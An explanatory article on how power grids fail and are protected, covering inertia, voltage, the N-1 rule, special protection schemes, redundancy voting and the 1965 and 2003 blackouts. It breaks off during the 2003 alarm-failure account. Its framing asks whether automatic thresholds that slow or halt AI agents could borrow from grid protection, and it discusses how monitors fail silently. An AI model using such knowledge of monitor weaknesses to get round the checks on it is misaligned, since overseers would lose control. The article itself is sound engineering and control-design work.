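# Wide-area monitoring and automatic protection in electric power grids, and whether the model transfers to interacting AI systems

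## How a power grid fails and what protects it

An electric power grid is a network of generators, high-voltage lines and substations that produces electricity and carries it to customers. Nearly all of it runs on alternating current, which goes through 50 cycles a second (50 hertz, or Hz) in Europe and 60 in North America. Large blackouts often begin with something minor. For example, a line sags into a tree and trips (disconnects automatically). Its load moves onto other lines, and some of those trip too. Engineers call this a cascade, a sequence of failures in which each one makes the next more likely.

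The last stages of a cascade can take seconds, which leaves people in a control room no time to act. In response, grid operators have developed wide-area monitoring, which tracks a whole grid at once using synchronised measurements, and automatic protection, which disconnects lines, generators or customers without waiting for a human decision. In 2025 and 2026 several researchers proposed similar automatic rules for AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions through software tools over many steps with limited human direction. The rules would slow or halt agents when a monitored quantity passes a threshold. Whether it makes sense to apply this approach to AI agents depends on the conditions that make protection possible in a grid, many of which are physical.

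### Balance, frequency and inertia

The blackout of August 14, 2003 hit an area with an estimated 50 million people. The official inquiry, the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004), gives two reasons why running a grid is hard. First, nobody can store large amounts of electricity economically, so generators must produce it the instant customers use it. Second, alternating current spreads over every available path, and operators cannot steer it with valves as they could a liquid. Batteries have made storage more practical since 2004, but supply and demand still have to match at every moment.

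A synchronous area is a region whose alternating-current generators all turn in step and share one frequency. Together they behave like one very large flywheel. When customers draw more power than the turbines supply, the difference comes out of the kinetic energy of the spinning rotors, so the rotors slow down and frequency falls. When there is too much generation, they speed up and frequency rises. ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, notes in its defence plan for continental Europe that frequency has the same value throughout the area, so a reading from any wall socket shows whether the whole area has a surplus or a deficit. Local values do swing around the common one for a while after a disturbance. The reading doesn't show where a deficit is, and it can be exactly 50 Hz while one line is badly overloaded or one region's voltage is far too high.

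How fast frequency falls depends on how much energy the rotors hold. Engineers express this as the inertia constant, H: stored kinetic energy divided by rated power, which comes out in seconds. A machine with H = 4 s could deliver its full rated power for four seconds from its rotation alone. Denholm, Mai and colleagues (2020), in *Inertia and the Power Grid*, give 2 to 7 seconds as the range for typical power plants. Kinetic energy goes with the square of speed, so a rotor that loses 2% of its energy loses about 1% of its speed. That is where the 2 in the standard equation comes from:

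df/dt = −(deficit × f₀) / (2H)

Here f₀ is the normal frequency, and the deficit is the missing power as a share of system capacity. If a 50 Hz grid with H = 5 s suddenly loses 10% of its supply, the load draws extra energy from the rotors, which store the equivalent of 5 seconds of full output. In one second it draws 0.1 seconds' worth, or 2% of the stored energy. This slows the rotors by 1%, which lowers the frequency by 0.5 Hz. After two seconds the frequency is 49.0 Hz, about where automatic disconnection of customers starts in continental Europe. If H were 2.5 s, the same loss would lower the frequency to 49.0 Hz in one second.

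Denholm and colleagues work through a case at 60 Hz in which thirty identical 1,000 MW generators, each with an inertia constant (H) of 4 s, serve 30,000 MW of demand and one fails. The other 29 must each supply an extra 34 MW from their rotational energy, so frequency falls by 0.26 Hz per second. It would reach 59.5 Hz, the threshold for disconnecting customers in most of the United States, in about two seconds. Motors add about 0.4 seconds, through their own inertia and because many draw less power as they slow. The size of the loss matters much more. Losing 2,000 MW leaves about one second, and losing 500 MW leaves more than six. Doubling the size of a grid doubles the stored energy while the largest power station stays the same size, so a large synchronous area can withstand the loss of a plant that would endanger a small one.

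Real events roughly fit the equation. In serious disturbances on the continental European grid, ENTSO-E found that an imbalance of 20% coincided with frequency changes of 0.5 to 1 Hz per second. With H = 5 s, the equation gives 1 Hz per second, the top of that range. A rate of 0.5 Hz per second would require an H near 10 s, more than ordinary plants have, so the response of loads and other generators probably also slowed the change.

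Inertia slows a fall in frequency but does not stop it. The first correction comes from governors, which detect a drop in a generator's speed and open valves to let more steam or water into the turbine. The valves take time to move, and a generator already running at full output cannot add power, although it contributes as much inertia as it would at half output. If frequency keeps falling, under-frequency load shedding automatically disconnects customers in stages.

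Wind and solar plants connect through inverters, power electronics that supply no inertia by default but can react faster than a steam valve. Denholm and colleagues therefore regard falling inertia as manageable, and the Nordic operators' experience so far supports them. According to the Nordic Analysis Group's *Requirements for Minimum Inertia in the Nordic Power System* (2025), stored energy in the Nordic synchronous area ranged from 110 to 270 gigawatt-seconds between 2020 and 2024. The operators require frequency to stay at or above 49.0 Hz after the largest single loss, currently 1,450 MW from the Swedish reactor Oskarshamn 3. By the equation above, if nothing else responded to that loss, frequency would fall to the limit in about five seconds at the 2024 average of 194 gigawatt-seconds, and in about three at the low of 110. The operators buy extra fast-acting reserves for hours when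 inertia is low, and they see no need yet to set a minimum for it.

### Reactive power and voltage

Voltage depends on a different balance, that of reactive power, the part of alternating-current power that does no net work. It is measured in megavolt-amperes reactive (Mvar). Bialek (2026), in *The 2025 Iberian Blackout*, explains it through stored energy. A coil stores energy in a magnetic field and a capacitor stores it in an electric field. On alternating current, each fills and empties twice per cycle, with one taking energy in while the other gives it back. By convention, coils, including those inside motors and transformers, "consume" reactive power, which lowers voltage, and capacitors "produce" it, which raises voltage.

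Reactive power travels badly. On a transmission line whose two ends differ little in phase, the flow is approximately

Q ≈ Vr × (Vs − Vr) / X

where Vs and Vr are the voltages at the sending and receiving ends and X is the line's reactance, its opposition to alternating current from magnetic effects. Reactance grows with length. Twice the distance therefore needs twice the voltage difference to deliver the same reactive power, and operators usually have to keep voltages within 10% of their nominal values. The remedy for a bad voltage has to stand close to the problem. A spare generator several hundred kilometres away can help with frequency and is nearly useless for voltage.

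A power line's magnetic field consumes reactive power in proportion to the square of the current, while its capacitance produces it in proportion to the square of the voltage, which hardly changes. A heavily loaded line is therefore a net consumer of reactive power, and a lightly loaded one can be a net producer. At night, voltage may rise so far that operators switch off some lines only to load the remaining ones more heavily. Generators with automatic voltage regulators adjust reactive power smoothly, and banks of coils and capacitors add or remove it in steps.

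A voltage drop can cause further drops. Many loads draw more current to compensate, which makes the lines consume more reactive power and lowers the voltage again, until relays disconnect customers or generators. Engineers long treated this process as the main voltage danger, but Bialek describes the Iberian blackout of April 2025 as the first major one caused by overvoltage.

### How an overload moves from line to line

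Suppose three identical parallel lines each carry 60% of their rating. If one trips, customers still draw the same power, so the other two carry 90% each. If a second trips, the last line carries 180% and will trip as well. Loadings of 60% and 90% are both within the rating, so an operator who looks only at present loadings may not see the collapse coming.

Real lines are rarely identical, which makes the problem worse. Power divides among the available paths in inverse proportion to impedance, the total opposition a path offers to alternating current. If one of two paths has half the impedance of the other, it takes two-thirds of the flow. If both are rated at 100 MW, the pair can carry only 150 MW before the lower-impedance path overloads, even though the other has half its capacity free. Operators shift that flow mainly by changing how much each generator produces, which is slow and indirect.

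An overloaded line heats up, expands and sags. If it comes too close to a tree, the current jumps the gap and causes a short circuit. Air temperature and wind affect how much a line can carry, so the same flow may be safe in March and dangerous in August. Operators typically work with a normal rating and a higher one for emergencies.

The standard defence is the N-1 rule, which requires a grid to survive the loss of any single major element. Three equal lines may therefore each carry at most two-thirds of their limit, because if one trips, the other two reach 100%. In general, each of n equal lines may carry at most (n − 1)/n of its limit. The example with lines at 60% meets the rule. After the first trip it no longer does, even though no line exceeds its limit, because losing either remaining line would put 180% on the other.

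The operators then have to identify the new worst case and prepare for it. The North American rules described by the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force gave them no more than 30 minutes to do so. In the three-line example, they would have to cut the total flow from 180 to 100 by raising generation on the receiving side and lowering it on the sending side. If that fell short, they would have to disconnect customers.

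N-1 relies on a second failure being unlikely during those 30 minutes. If two lines each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of tripping in a given half-hour, and the trips were independent, the chance of losing both would be one in a million. The chance is higher for lines that share a tower or a storm, because their failures are not independent. A line whose loading has just risen from 60% to 90% on a hot afternoon is also more likely to trip than one in a thousand. The Task Force similarly says that several failures in one area probably depend on each other, and that planning studies should anticipate them. In a few places, such as dense cities, operators prepare for two simultaneous losses.

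### Protecting one machine and protecting the grid

Relays trigger most trips. A relay measures current, voltage or frequency and signals a switch to open when the reading passes a limit. The simplest kind responds to high current. A distance relay, common on transmission lines, divides voltage by current, and a low result usually means a short circuit nearby. High current at low voltage also gives a low result, so a heavy overload can produce the same reading as a distant fault.

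These relays each protect one piece of equipment, and they can all work as designed while the grid fails. Opening an overloaded line protects that line but shifts its load onto neighbouring lines. Disconnecting a generator at low frequency protects its turbine blades from damaging vibration but worsens the power shortage that lowered the frequency. Load shedding therefore has to start at a higher frequency than generator disconnection.

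A special protection scheme automatically protects the grid as a whole rather than one piece of equipment. The Nordic Analysis Group describes one at Olkiluoto 3, a Finnish nuclear reactor. Losing the reactor could remove 1,600 MW, more than the 1,450 MW for which the Nordic operators prepare. When it trips, the scheme also disconnects 300 MW of load, which limits the shortfall to 1,300 MW. This load has no fault of its own, and is disconnected to hold the frequency for the rest of the grid.

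Under-frequency load shedding also serves the whole grid, but it needs only local relays with thresholds that planners set in advance. The relays do not need to communicate with each other because they all measure the same frequency. Planners still have to coordinate, and ENTSO-E's principle is to spread the disconnection steps evenly over the synchronous area, since an uneven response could itself trigger further trips.

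Protection can fail by not acting when it should or by acting when it should not. In engineering terms, dependability is the chance of avoiding the first failure, and security is the chance of avoiding the second. Improving one usually worsens the other, because a more sensitive setting detects more real faults but also responds to more harmless swings.

### What operators can see, and how quickly

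Control room operators use an energy management system, software that processes measurements and raises alarms. Its data come from SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), which collects measurements from substations every few seconds and sends commands back. One application uses these data to adjust generators automatically as demand drifts. Alarm software compares readings with limits, so that nobody has to scan thousands of values. When no alarms appear, operators can't tell from the screen whether the grid is healthy or the alarm software has stopped, as it had in an Ohio control room in August 2003.

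Raw readings are incomplete and some are wrong. A state estimator fits a model of the grid to live measurements to infer its full condition, meaning the size and angle of the voltage at every bus (a junction where lines, generators and loads meet). The usual method is weighted least squares: the software looks for the state x that minimises

Σ [zᵢ − hᵢ(x)]² / σᵢ²

where zᵢ is a measurement, hᵢ(x) is the value the model predicts for it, and σᵢ is the typical error of that meter. Accurate meters count for more, and a faulty reading stands out because it disagrees with the rest. The method depends on an up-to-date model. If the model still includes a line that has tripped, the fit comes out poor or the calculation never settles on an answer.

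Contingency analysis applies the N-1 rule by simulating the loss of one element after another and checking each result for overloads and unacceptable voltages. It shows operators which loss would do the most damage before it happens. Each simulation starts from the estimated state, so the analysis depends on a good estimate. Reliability coordinators, the North American bodies that watch over several operators' grids at once, depend on these tools for their wider regions.

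The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which oversees grid reliability, collects reports of failures in these tools. Its *Analysis and Risk Mitigations for Loss of EMS Functions (2018–2020)* (2021) covers 220 failures, with a median length of about an hour. In 103 of them, the state estimator or the contingency analysis had failed. None of the 220 led to a loss of generation, lines or customers' supply. This is only partly reassuring, because an hour without these tools does little harm unless something else breaks in that hour. The yearly count fell from 88 to 58, but a standard that took effect in April 2019 narrowed what companies must report, and NERC thinks some of them stopped reporting partial failures.

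The various layers of protection and control work at very different speeds:

| Time scale | What happens on the grid | What responds |
|---|---|---|
| Fractions of a second | Short circuits; generators can fall out of step within a few cycles | Relays on individual equipment |
| Seconds | Frequency falls after a large loss | Inertia at once, then governors, then load shedding |
| Every few seconds | Flows and voltages shift | SCADA updates readings and alarms |
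| Minutes | Lines heat and sag; the N-1 margin may be gone | State estimator, contingency analysis, operators |
| Up to 30 minutes | The grid remains exposed to a second loss | Operators restore N-1 |

Load shedding belongs in the row for seconds because frequency takes that long to fall to the threshold, after which the relays act in milliseconds. In Denholm and colleagues' example, the fall takes about two seconds, during which SCADA may deliver one new set of readings or none. Phasor measurement units report many times a second and so record the fall in much finer detail, but an operator still cannot read the data, decide and act in two seconds. Any response in that time has to be automatic, using settings that people chose beforehand. Operators can do most in the slower phase that often comes first, when lines are warming and tripping one at a time, provided their screens show this happening.

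## Automatic schemes that act on a whole grid, from 1965

At 5:16 p.m. on November 9, 1965, a relay at the Sir Adam Beck No. 2 hydroelectric plant, on the Ontario side of the Niagara River, disconnected one of five lines carrying power north towards Toronto. The line had no fault. The Federal Power Commission (1965), which investigated the blackout for President Johnson, traced the trip to the relay's setting of about 375 MW, well below what the line could carry. Average flow on the line had risen to 356 MW, and an ordinary fluctuation took it past the setting. The people running the Ontario system did not know about the setting. When the line tripped, its flow moved to the other four and pushed each of them above its own relay's setting, and all four tripped within about two and a half seconds.

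About 1,500 MW that had been serving the Toronto area reversed direction and surged into New York State, where the lines could not carry it. Within about five seconds, the region had broken into separate islands, some with too much generation and others with too little. The blackout affected about 30 million people, and parts of the region had no power for more than half a day.

New York City and most of New England still had power after those first seconds, but they collapsed 7 to 12 minutes later as frequency fell. Consolidated Edison, which supplied New York City, had 47 steam units running with about 1,100 MW to spare. The extra burden on them was 600 to 800 MW at first and later well over 1,000 MW, so the reserve was roughly sufficient on paper. But about 350 MW of it was in one large unit, which added only 110 MW before the system went down. The National Research Council's *Controlling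 Power Systems* states that companies tend to hold their reserves on few units, and that operators and central controls often need tens of minutes to restore frequency after a large upset.

The alternative was to disconnect some customers. Consolidated Edison's system operator had full authority to do this, and seven minutes was long enough for a person to decide. But the operator had no rule, agreed beforehand, for which cut to make at which reading. No standing instruction named a frequency for disconnecting customers, and the industry's operating guide made staying connected to neighbouring systems a prime consideration. The Federal Power Commission thought that timely load shedding might have saved the city from the blackout, but it left open whether utilities should rely on automatic devices or on better criteria for operators.

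Utilities mostly chose automatic devices, and under-frequency load shedding spread slowly through North America from the late 1960s. When the mid-Atlantic power pool had a blackout in 1967, only one of its twelve members, Jersey Central, could drop load automatically. The pool's dispatchers ordered a 5% cut in voltage to reduce demand as frequency fell, but it came too late to help.

### Shedding load in stages

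In continental Europe the stages of load shedding run from 49.0 Hz down to 48.0 Hz. Suppose there are six stages, 0.2 Hz apart, and each disconnects a different 7% of the load. With an inertia constant of 5 s, every 1% of missing supply lowers the frequency of a 50 Hz grid by 0.05 Hz per second. If the grid suddenly loses 20% of its supply, frequency falls by 1 Hz per second and reaches 49.0 Hz after one second. The first stage cuts the deficit to 13%, and the fall slows to 0.65 Hz per second. The second stage, at 48.8 Hz, leaves a deficit of 6% and a fall of 0.3 Hz per second. The third, at 48.6 Hz, turns the deficit into a 1% surplus, and frequency starts to recover about two seconds after the loss. The last three stages never act. (This ignores governors, and the fraction of a second that relays and switches need.)

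If the grid had lost 10% instead, the same settings would have stopped the fall after two stages. Because the relays use only local readings, the scheme keeps working if communications fail or the grid splits. After a split, each island has its own frequency, and its relays respond to the balance of supply and demand within it. In the first moments after the 1965 break-up, generators around Niagara were speeding up while frequency in New York City was falling, so identical relays in both places would have disconnected customers only in the city.

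If frequency is falling at 1 Hz per second, a gap of 0.2 Hz between stages leaves 0.2 seconds to disconnect one group of customers before frequency reaches the next threshold. If the switches take longer, the next stage may act unnecessarily. Shedding too much load drives frequency up and can trip generators for overspeed.

Motors cause a different difficulty, which GE Vernova's *Load Shedding, Load Restoration and Generator Protection* lists among the special problems of load shedding. When a substation briefly loses its supply, its motors keep spinning and generate a voltage whose frequency drops as they slow. A relay measuring that voltage may disconnect customers even though the wider grid is healthy. Engineers can prevent this by adding a short delay, but the relay then responds more slowly to a real shortage.

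Load shedding also has limits that changing its settings cannot remove. In continental Europe it begins only after frequency has fallen by 1 hertz. In 1965 the main lines across New York State opened 0.9 seconds after the last of the Beck lines tripped, because the Niagara generators had fallen out of step with the rest. A frequency threshold could not have prevented that. Load shedding does not correct high voltage either, which was the problem in Spain in April 2025. Disconnecting customers reduces the load on lines, which can raise voltage further.

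### The parts of a special protection scheme

A scheme can act sooner if it is triggered by the failure itself rather than by the fall in frequency that follows. One such scheme worked during the 1965 blackout. New York's state power authority ran a hydroelectric plant on the St. Lawrence River, near Massena, with 16 generators producing about 700 MW. Two 230 kV lines connected it to the main New York grid. Less than five seconds after the first relay operated at Beck, both lines opened, and the scheme immediately tripped five of the generators. If all 16 were sharing the output equally, this removed about 220 MW.

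The remaining generators kept supplying two aluminium companies, the city of Plattsburgh and its air base. According to the Federal Power Commission, keeping all 16 connected would probably have caused a surge that blacked out the surrounding area too. The Beck plant had no relays to trip its generators in this way. Planners had prepared for the loss of lines at the St. Lawrence plant, but nobody had anticipated losing all five lines north from Beck at once.

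*Nordic perspective on System Integrity Protection Schemes in relation to capacity allocation* (Malmer, Rolander and colleagues, 2025) describes such schemes as an input, an output and logic that links them. At the St. Lawrence plant, the input was the opening of the two lines, and the output was the order to trip five generators. Many schemes also have an arming step, in which operators or a computer choose the action in advance to suit present conditions.

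Take an invented example: a remote plant with eight generators of 100 MW each and two lines to the grid. Simulations show that if one line trips, the plant can stay in step while sending 500 MW over the other. When another line deeper in the grid is out for maintenance, the limit is 400 MW. The arming table follows directly:

| Generators running at full output | Number to trip, all other lines in service | Number to trip, one other line out |
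|---|---|---|
| 4 or fewer | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 |
| 6 | 1 | 2 |
| 7 | 2 | 3 |
| 8 | 3 | 4 |

When seven generators are running and all other lines are in service, operators arm two of the generators. If one of the plant's lines trips, the logic only has to confirm that the line has opened and signal those two generators. It can act in a fraction of a second because it has no calculation to do.

Real tables use more conditions. NERC's *Special Protection Systems (SPS) and Remedial Action Schemes (RAS)* (2013) names the pattern of generation and load, reactive power reserves and the loading of particular lines as examples. A scheme can be in service but not armed when conditions do not call for it, so control-room screens need to show both states.

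The invented plant also shows why operators want these schemes. Without one, the N-1 rule would hold the plant to 500 MW at all times, since either line could trip. With one, it can send 800 MW. A third line would achieve the same, but it would cost far more and might never get a permit. Malmer and colleagues calculated that remedial actions by Statnett, the Norwegian transmission operator, were worth at least €10 million in November and December 2024 because they let the electricity market use more of the grid's capacity. (The figure covers remedial actions in general and not only automatic schemes.)

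The extra capacity makes the grid dependent on the scheme. The invented plant can survive the loss of a line at 500 MW whether or not the scheme works, but at 800 MW its generators fall out of step if the scheme fails.

### Named failures and measured conditions

Engineers call the St. Lawrence scheme event-based because it responds to a discrete event, such as the opening of a particular line. Load shedding is response-based because it responds to a measured quantity, in this case frequency. Some schemes, which NERC calls parameter-based, lie between the two. They respond to a sudden change in power flow or voltage angle, which can show that a distant switch has opened even when the scheme receives no direct signal from the switch.

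Event-based schemes are the usual choice against instability, which can develop within a second, but they do not respond to failures left out of their design. A response-based scheme covers any failure that moves the measured quantity far enough, even one that nobody anticipated, but it has to wait for that movement.

Event-based schemes also multiply, because each failure on the list needs its own detection, signalling and settings. In *System Integrity Protection Schemes in the Nordics*, Malmer, Samuelsson and colleagues (2025) argue that wide-area response-based schemes could be simpler, because they directly measure how the grid reacts to both the failure and the corrective action. Nordic transmission operators, except Iceland's Landsnet, remain cautious about them, citing complexity, vulnerability and cybersecurity.

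Both kinds depend on studies done in advance. For load shedding, planners assume a range of deficits, a level of inertia and the amount of demand behind each relay. Demand can change after the study. If a district now has enough rooftop solar panels to export power at noon, disconnecting it then makes the shortage worse. An arming table requires much more study, because planners simulate each failure under many combinations of generation, demand and line outages, and look for an action that keeps the grid stable in each case. When a failure occurs, the scheme picks the action from the table in milliseconds.

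In North America, NERC recommended that each application for a new scheme list the failures and grid conditions its designers had studied, and show what would happen if the scheme worked, failed to act or acted without cause. Henneberg and Erwin's *NERC Standard PRC-012-2 Remedial Action Schemes* adds a check for conflicts with other schemes. These checks do not protect against a failure that the studies left out. The utilities affected in 1965 had carried out stability studies, but according to the Federal Power Commission, these had not included an emergency as large as the one that occurred.

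The studies also go out of date as the grid changes. Fingrid, the Finnish operator, told Malmer and colleagues that it is dismantling an old scheme in northern Finland that no longer suits the grid. Statnett's staff change the settings of schemes about 2,000 times a year, mostly by arming and disarming them by hand. Statnett worries about this growing complexity, but it regards the schemes as necessary and wants to automate the procedures. E.ON, which runs a regional grid in Sweden, for now does not want such schemes in the meshed part of its network, where the outcome could depend on which scheme acted first.

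### Failing to act and acting falsely

The relay setting behind the 1965 blackout was an attempt to improve dependability. In 1956 a breaker at Beck had failed to open during a fault, and the plant lost all its generation. In 1963 Ontario Hydro modified the backup relays to also detect faults beyond the next switching station, which required a threshold of 375 MW, well below the lines' capacity. This was harmless in 1963, when flows were far below the threshold, but by November 1965 they no longer were.

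With a single relay, engineers have to trade dependability against security in this way. With several, they can improve both. Call a complete chain from measurement to trip signal a channel. Suppose each channel has a 1% chance of failing to act when needed and a 0.1% chance of acting falsely, and suppose the channels fail independently of each other. The results for four common arrangements are:

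| Arrangement | Fails to act | Acts falsely |
|---|---|---|
| One channel | 1% | 0.1% |
| Either of two channels is enough (one-of-two) | 0.01% | 0.2% |
| Both of two channels must agree (two-of-two) | 2% | 0.0001% |
| At least two of three must agree (two-of-three) | 0.03% | 0.0003% |

One-of-two fails only if both channels fail, which has a chance of 0.01 × 0.01, but a false signal from either one is enough to trip something. Two-of-two reverses this. For two-of-three, if p is the chance that one channel goes wrong, the chance that at least two do is

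3p²(1 − p) + p³

With p = 0.01 this gives 0.000298, or about 0.03%. With p = 0.001 it gives about 0.0003%. So compared with a single channel, two-of-three voting reduces failures to act by a factor of more than 30 and false actions by a factor of more than 300. One-of-two is slightly more dependable than two-of-three, but it acts falsely several hundred times as often.

The best arrangement also depends on how often the grid needs the scheme. The 1% chance of a missed action applies each time the scheme should act. Suppose the 0.1% chance of a false action applies to each year of waiting, and the grid needs the scheme once in ten years. A single channel then has a 0.1% chance per year of each kind of error. Adding a second channel in a one-of-two arrangement cuts the yearly chance of a missed action to 0.001% but raises the yearly chance of a false one to 0.2%.

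The harm from each error also matters. DNV, an engineering consultancy, told Malmer and colleagues that a failure to act is generally worse than a false action, and they found the same view in earlier literature. That makes sense for the invented plant running at 800 MW, where a missed action means instability and a false one means losing a few generators. For the larger schemes that guard against extreme events, however, NERC puts security first. Its standards do not require a grid to ride through such events, so a missed action breaks no requirement, while a false one disturbs a healthy grid. Where the extreme event could bring down an entire synchronous area, NERC wants both security and dependability and suggests voting.

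Voting determines only whether the scheme acts, and the switches may still fail to open. One remedy is over-arming. If the grid needs two generators to trip, operators arm three, so that two still trip if one switch sticks. The studies then have to show that losing all three is also safe.

All the percentages in the table depend on the channels failing independently. Suppose that one failure in ten comes from something the three channels share, such as an error in identical software. The shared fault gives a 0.1% chance that all three fail to act. The remaining failures, at 0.9% per channel, add about 0.02%. Two-of-three voting now fails to act about 0.12% of the time, four times the figure in the table. The chance of false action rises more than thirtyfold, from 0.0003% to about 0.01%, and nearly all of it comes from the shared fault. Adding more channels with the same software would not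 reduce the risk from the shared fault.

The lines at Beck had this weakness in 1965. Each had its own backup relay, but every relay's threshold was too low, so the first trip set off the other four.

North American design rules mainly address the failure of one component at a time. NERC lists what designers may need to duplicate: the sources of current and voltage readings, measuring devices, communication channels, computers, control circuits, trip coils and, in some cases, batteries. Two computers running the same faulty program would satisfy such rules, since either can break down without disabling the other. To protect against shared software errors, the duplicates must differ, for example by using equipment from separate manufacturers or programs written by separate teams. Henneberg and Erwin give examples of this approach for communications, including microwave links that use different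 frequencies. However, staff then have to maintain and test several designs, and programmers working from the same specification can still make the same mistake.

### How many schemes there are

*Industry experience with special protection schemes* (Anderson and LeReverend, 1996) reported a joint survey by two engineering bodies, the IEEE and CIGRE. They asked people who designed and operated schemes how reliably the schemes had performed, what reliability criteria the designers had used, and how the designers had analysed whether a design met those criteria.

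Later inventories mainly cover how many schemes exist and what they do. NERC's figures for 2011 add up to 462 schemes in eight North American regions, including 192 in the western region, 117 in the northeastern region and 6 in the Southwest Power Pool. Henneberg and Erwin give a total of 552, after replacing the western figure with 282 from a database of April 2016. They kept the other seven figures from the earlier inventory, so their total mixes two dates. Some of the western increase may come from different record-keeping.

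NERC compiled its inventory partly because the regions interpreted the definition of a scheme differently and so counted different things. It proposed a list of 13 types of equipment that should not count as schemes. Its definition excludes under-frequency load shedding.

The Nordic comparison includes load shedding, with one entry per operator however many relays are involved. Malmer and colleagues treat all the measurements and actions directed at one instance of a dangerous condition, such as the overload of a particular corridor, as a single scheme. They surveyed and interviewed the five national transmission operators, two Swedish regional grid companies and two industry firms. Because schemes are hard to separate from each other, they report ranges:

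| Estimated number of schemes | Operators |
|---|---|
| More than 100 | Statnett (Norway) |
| 10 to 100 | Energinet (Denmark), Landsnet (Iceland), Svenska kraftnät (Sweden) |
| Fewer than 10 | Fingrid (Finland), E.ON and Vattenfall (regional, Sweden) |

Malmer and colleagues suggest that Norway may lead because its grid is weaker and more decentralised than those of Sweden and Finland, so it gains more from each scheme. Most Norwegian schemes trip generators, disconnect load or reroute power to prevent overloads on specific lines. Sweden has fewer schemes but the widest variety, with 17 pairings of a problem and a remedy. Load shedding against frequency instability is the only pairing that all seven operators use.

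Few of the organisations that Malmer and colleagues interviewed estimate the probability of failure before they install a new scheme, and only Energinet said it does a cost-benefit analysis first. Most of the others therefore balance dependability against security without numbers like those in the voting table.

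## The alarm failure of 14 August 2003

In 2003 the area around Cleveland and Akron had no automatic scheme to shed load when voltage fell or lines overloaded, so it depended on people noticing trouble and acting on it. FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, ran the grid there, and the Midwest Independent System Operator (MISO) was its reliability coordinator. On the afternoon of August 14 both lost, for unrelated reasons, the tools that should have warned them. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force reconstructed the afternoon's events from computer records, interviews and recorded phone calls.

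### MISO's state estimator

MISO normally ran its state estimator every five minutes and its contingency analysis less often, and it regarded both tools as still under development. At about 12:15 the estimator's results stopped fitting the measurements. A 230 kV line owned by the utility Cinergy had gone out of service, but the model still included it because nobody had yet linked that line's status to the software. An analyst switched off the five-minute trigger while he looked for the problem, which was normal procedure. By 13:07 he had corrected the model and got good results from both tools. He then went to lunch without switching the trigger back on.

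A colleague noticed at about 14:40. By then another line, the 345 kV Stuart-Atlanta line in southern Ohio, had tripped after touching a tree. It was in the area of a neighbouring reliability coordinator, PJM, and its status was not linked to MISO's model either. The estimator failed again. MISO's staff checked the database where companies post their outages, but the line's owner had not posted this one.

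Shortly after 15:00 an engineer identified the line causing the problem. According to one of the two timelines in the Task Force's report, he got a valid solution by removing it from the model. But the operators' outage schedule showed the line in service, so he put it back, and the estimator failed again. MISO didn't phone PJM to ask about the line until about 15:29. Contingency analysis worked again at 15:41, and both it and the estimator were back in full automatic operation by 16:04, two minutes before the cascade began.

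The loss of the Stuart-Atlanta line mattered only because it left MISO without a usable estimate, and therefore without contingency analysis, while FirstEnergy's lines were tripping. It had almost no effect on flows around Cleveland.

MISO had two other ways to spot trouble. One was a program that monitored flowgates, groups of lines likely to become bottlenecks. It took its outage information from the same database, which companies did not have to update in real time. NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) concludes that with up-to-date data the program would have shown a dangerous condition on FirstEnergy's grid as early as 15:10. The other was a stream of alarms from FirstEnergy's circuit breakers, which reached MISO's screens correctly. But each alarm named only the breaker, so operators had to look up which line it belonged to. They missed the alarm for the first FirstEnergy line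 to trip and found it in the log that evening.

### A stalled process and its backup

In the early afternoon, FirstEnergy's operators were uneasy about low voltages and phoned power plants to ask for more reactive power. At 13:31 a 597 MW generator at Eastlake, on Lake Erie, tripped. Replacing its output with imports put more load on the lines into Cleveland. The operators did not check whether the grid could survive a further loss, and nobody consulted their contingency analysis tool that afternoon. The tool's automatic mode had given trouble since 1995, so FirstEnergy expected staff to run it by hand when in doubt.

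The alarms came from FirstEnergy's energy management system, an XA/21 made by GE. The last valid one arrived at 14:14. Soon afterwards the alarm process stalled while handling an event, and new data piled up until they overflowed the memory set aside for them. Within about ten minutes, terminals in some substations also stopped working, which FirstEnergy attributed to a similar backlog.

At 14:41 the server hosting the alarm process failed. As designed, the system moved all the programs on that server to a standby. The alarm process was still stalled after the move, and the standby failed 13 minutes later.

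The standby server could have made up for broken hardware, but the fault moved to it along with the program. Voting channels that run identical software have the same weakness. The second failure also stopped functions that had survived the first, including the automatic adjustment of generators, although the Task Force found no sign that this contributed to the blackout. Restarting the alarm program would not necessarily have helped, since the alarms stayed frozen after computer staff restarted the main server at 15:08.

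### Why nobody noticed

Engineers can set up an alarm system to report its own failure, but FirstEnergy's had no such function, so the only sign of the failure was the absence of alarms. NERC estimates that on a typical day the system would have printed scores of routine alarms in the 90 minutes it took the operators to grow suspicious.

Suppose alarms usually numbered 60 in 90 minutes and arrived at random. The average would be 10 every 15 minutes, and the chance of 15 minutes with none would be e⁻¹⁰, about 1 in 22,000. Real alarms come in clusters, so long gaps are more common than this. Even so, a simple timer that warned staff after 15 minutes without an alarm would have gone off just before 14:30. Both servers were still running then, and the first of the three lines FirstEnergy lost did not trip until 15:05.

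Other displays failed in ways that were easy to overlook. The paper strip charts in the control room kept scrolling, but their pens drew flat lines at the last valid reading. A few charts with their own direct connections kept working, though they mostly showed frequency, which reveals little about an overloaded line. With both servers down, screens that normally refreshed in one to three seconds took as long as 59 seconds.

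FirstEnergy's computer staff knew that something was wrong because the system paged them when the terminals failed and again when each server failed. The Task Force found no indication that they told the control room. According to NERC, even after the second server failed, the staff knew only that a server and its programs had gone down. They did not know that the alarm program had stopped working 40 minutes earlier.

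The restart at 15:08 seemed to have fixed everything, because diagnostics showed that all the expected processes were running. This check can't detect a program caught in an endless loop, since such a program is still running. Staff would have had to test the output, for example by sending a dummy event through the system and waiting for the alarm. They didn't do this or ask the operators whether the alarms had come back.

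One operator's log has an entry about the loss of alarms at 14:14, but he may have written it later. The first firm evidence that anyone in the control room knew the alarms had failed is from 15:42, when an operator told the computer staff, "I think we've got something seriously sick." They discussed restarting the whole system, but the operators decided against it because the grid was already in a precarious state and a restart would have left them with even less to work with for some time. FirstEnergy restarted the system early the next morning, and the alarms returned.

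### Three lines and the trees beneath them

While the alarms were silent, FirstEnergy lost three 345 kV lines:

| Line | Tripped for good | Load when it tripped, as a share of emergency rating |
|---|---|---|
| Harding-Chamberlin | 15:05 | 44% |
| Hanna-Juniper | 15:32 | 88% |
| Star-South Canton | 15:41 | 93% |

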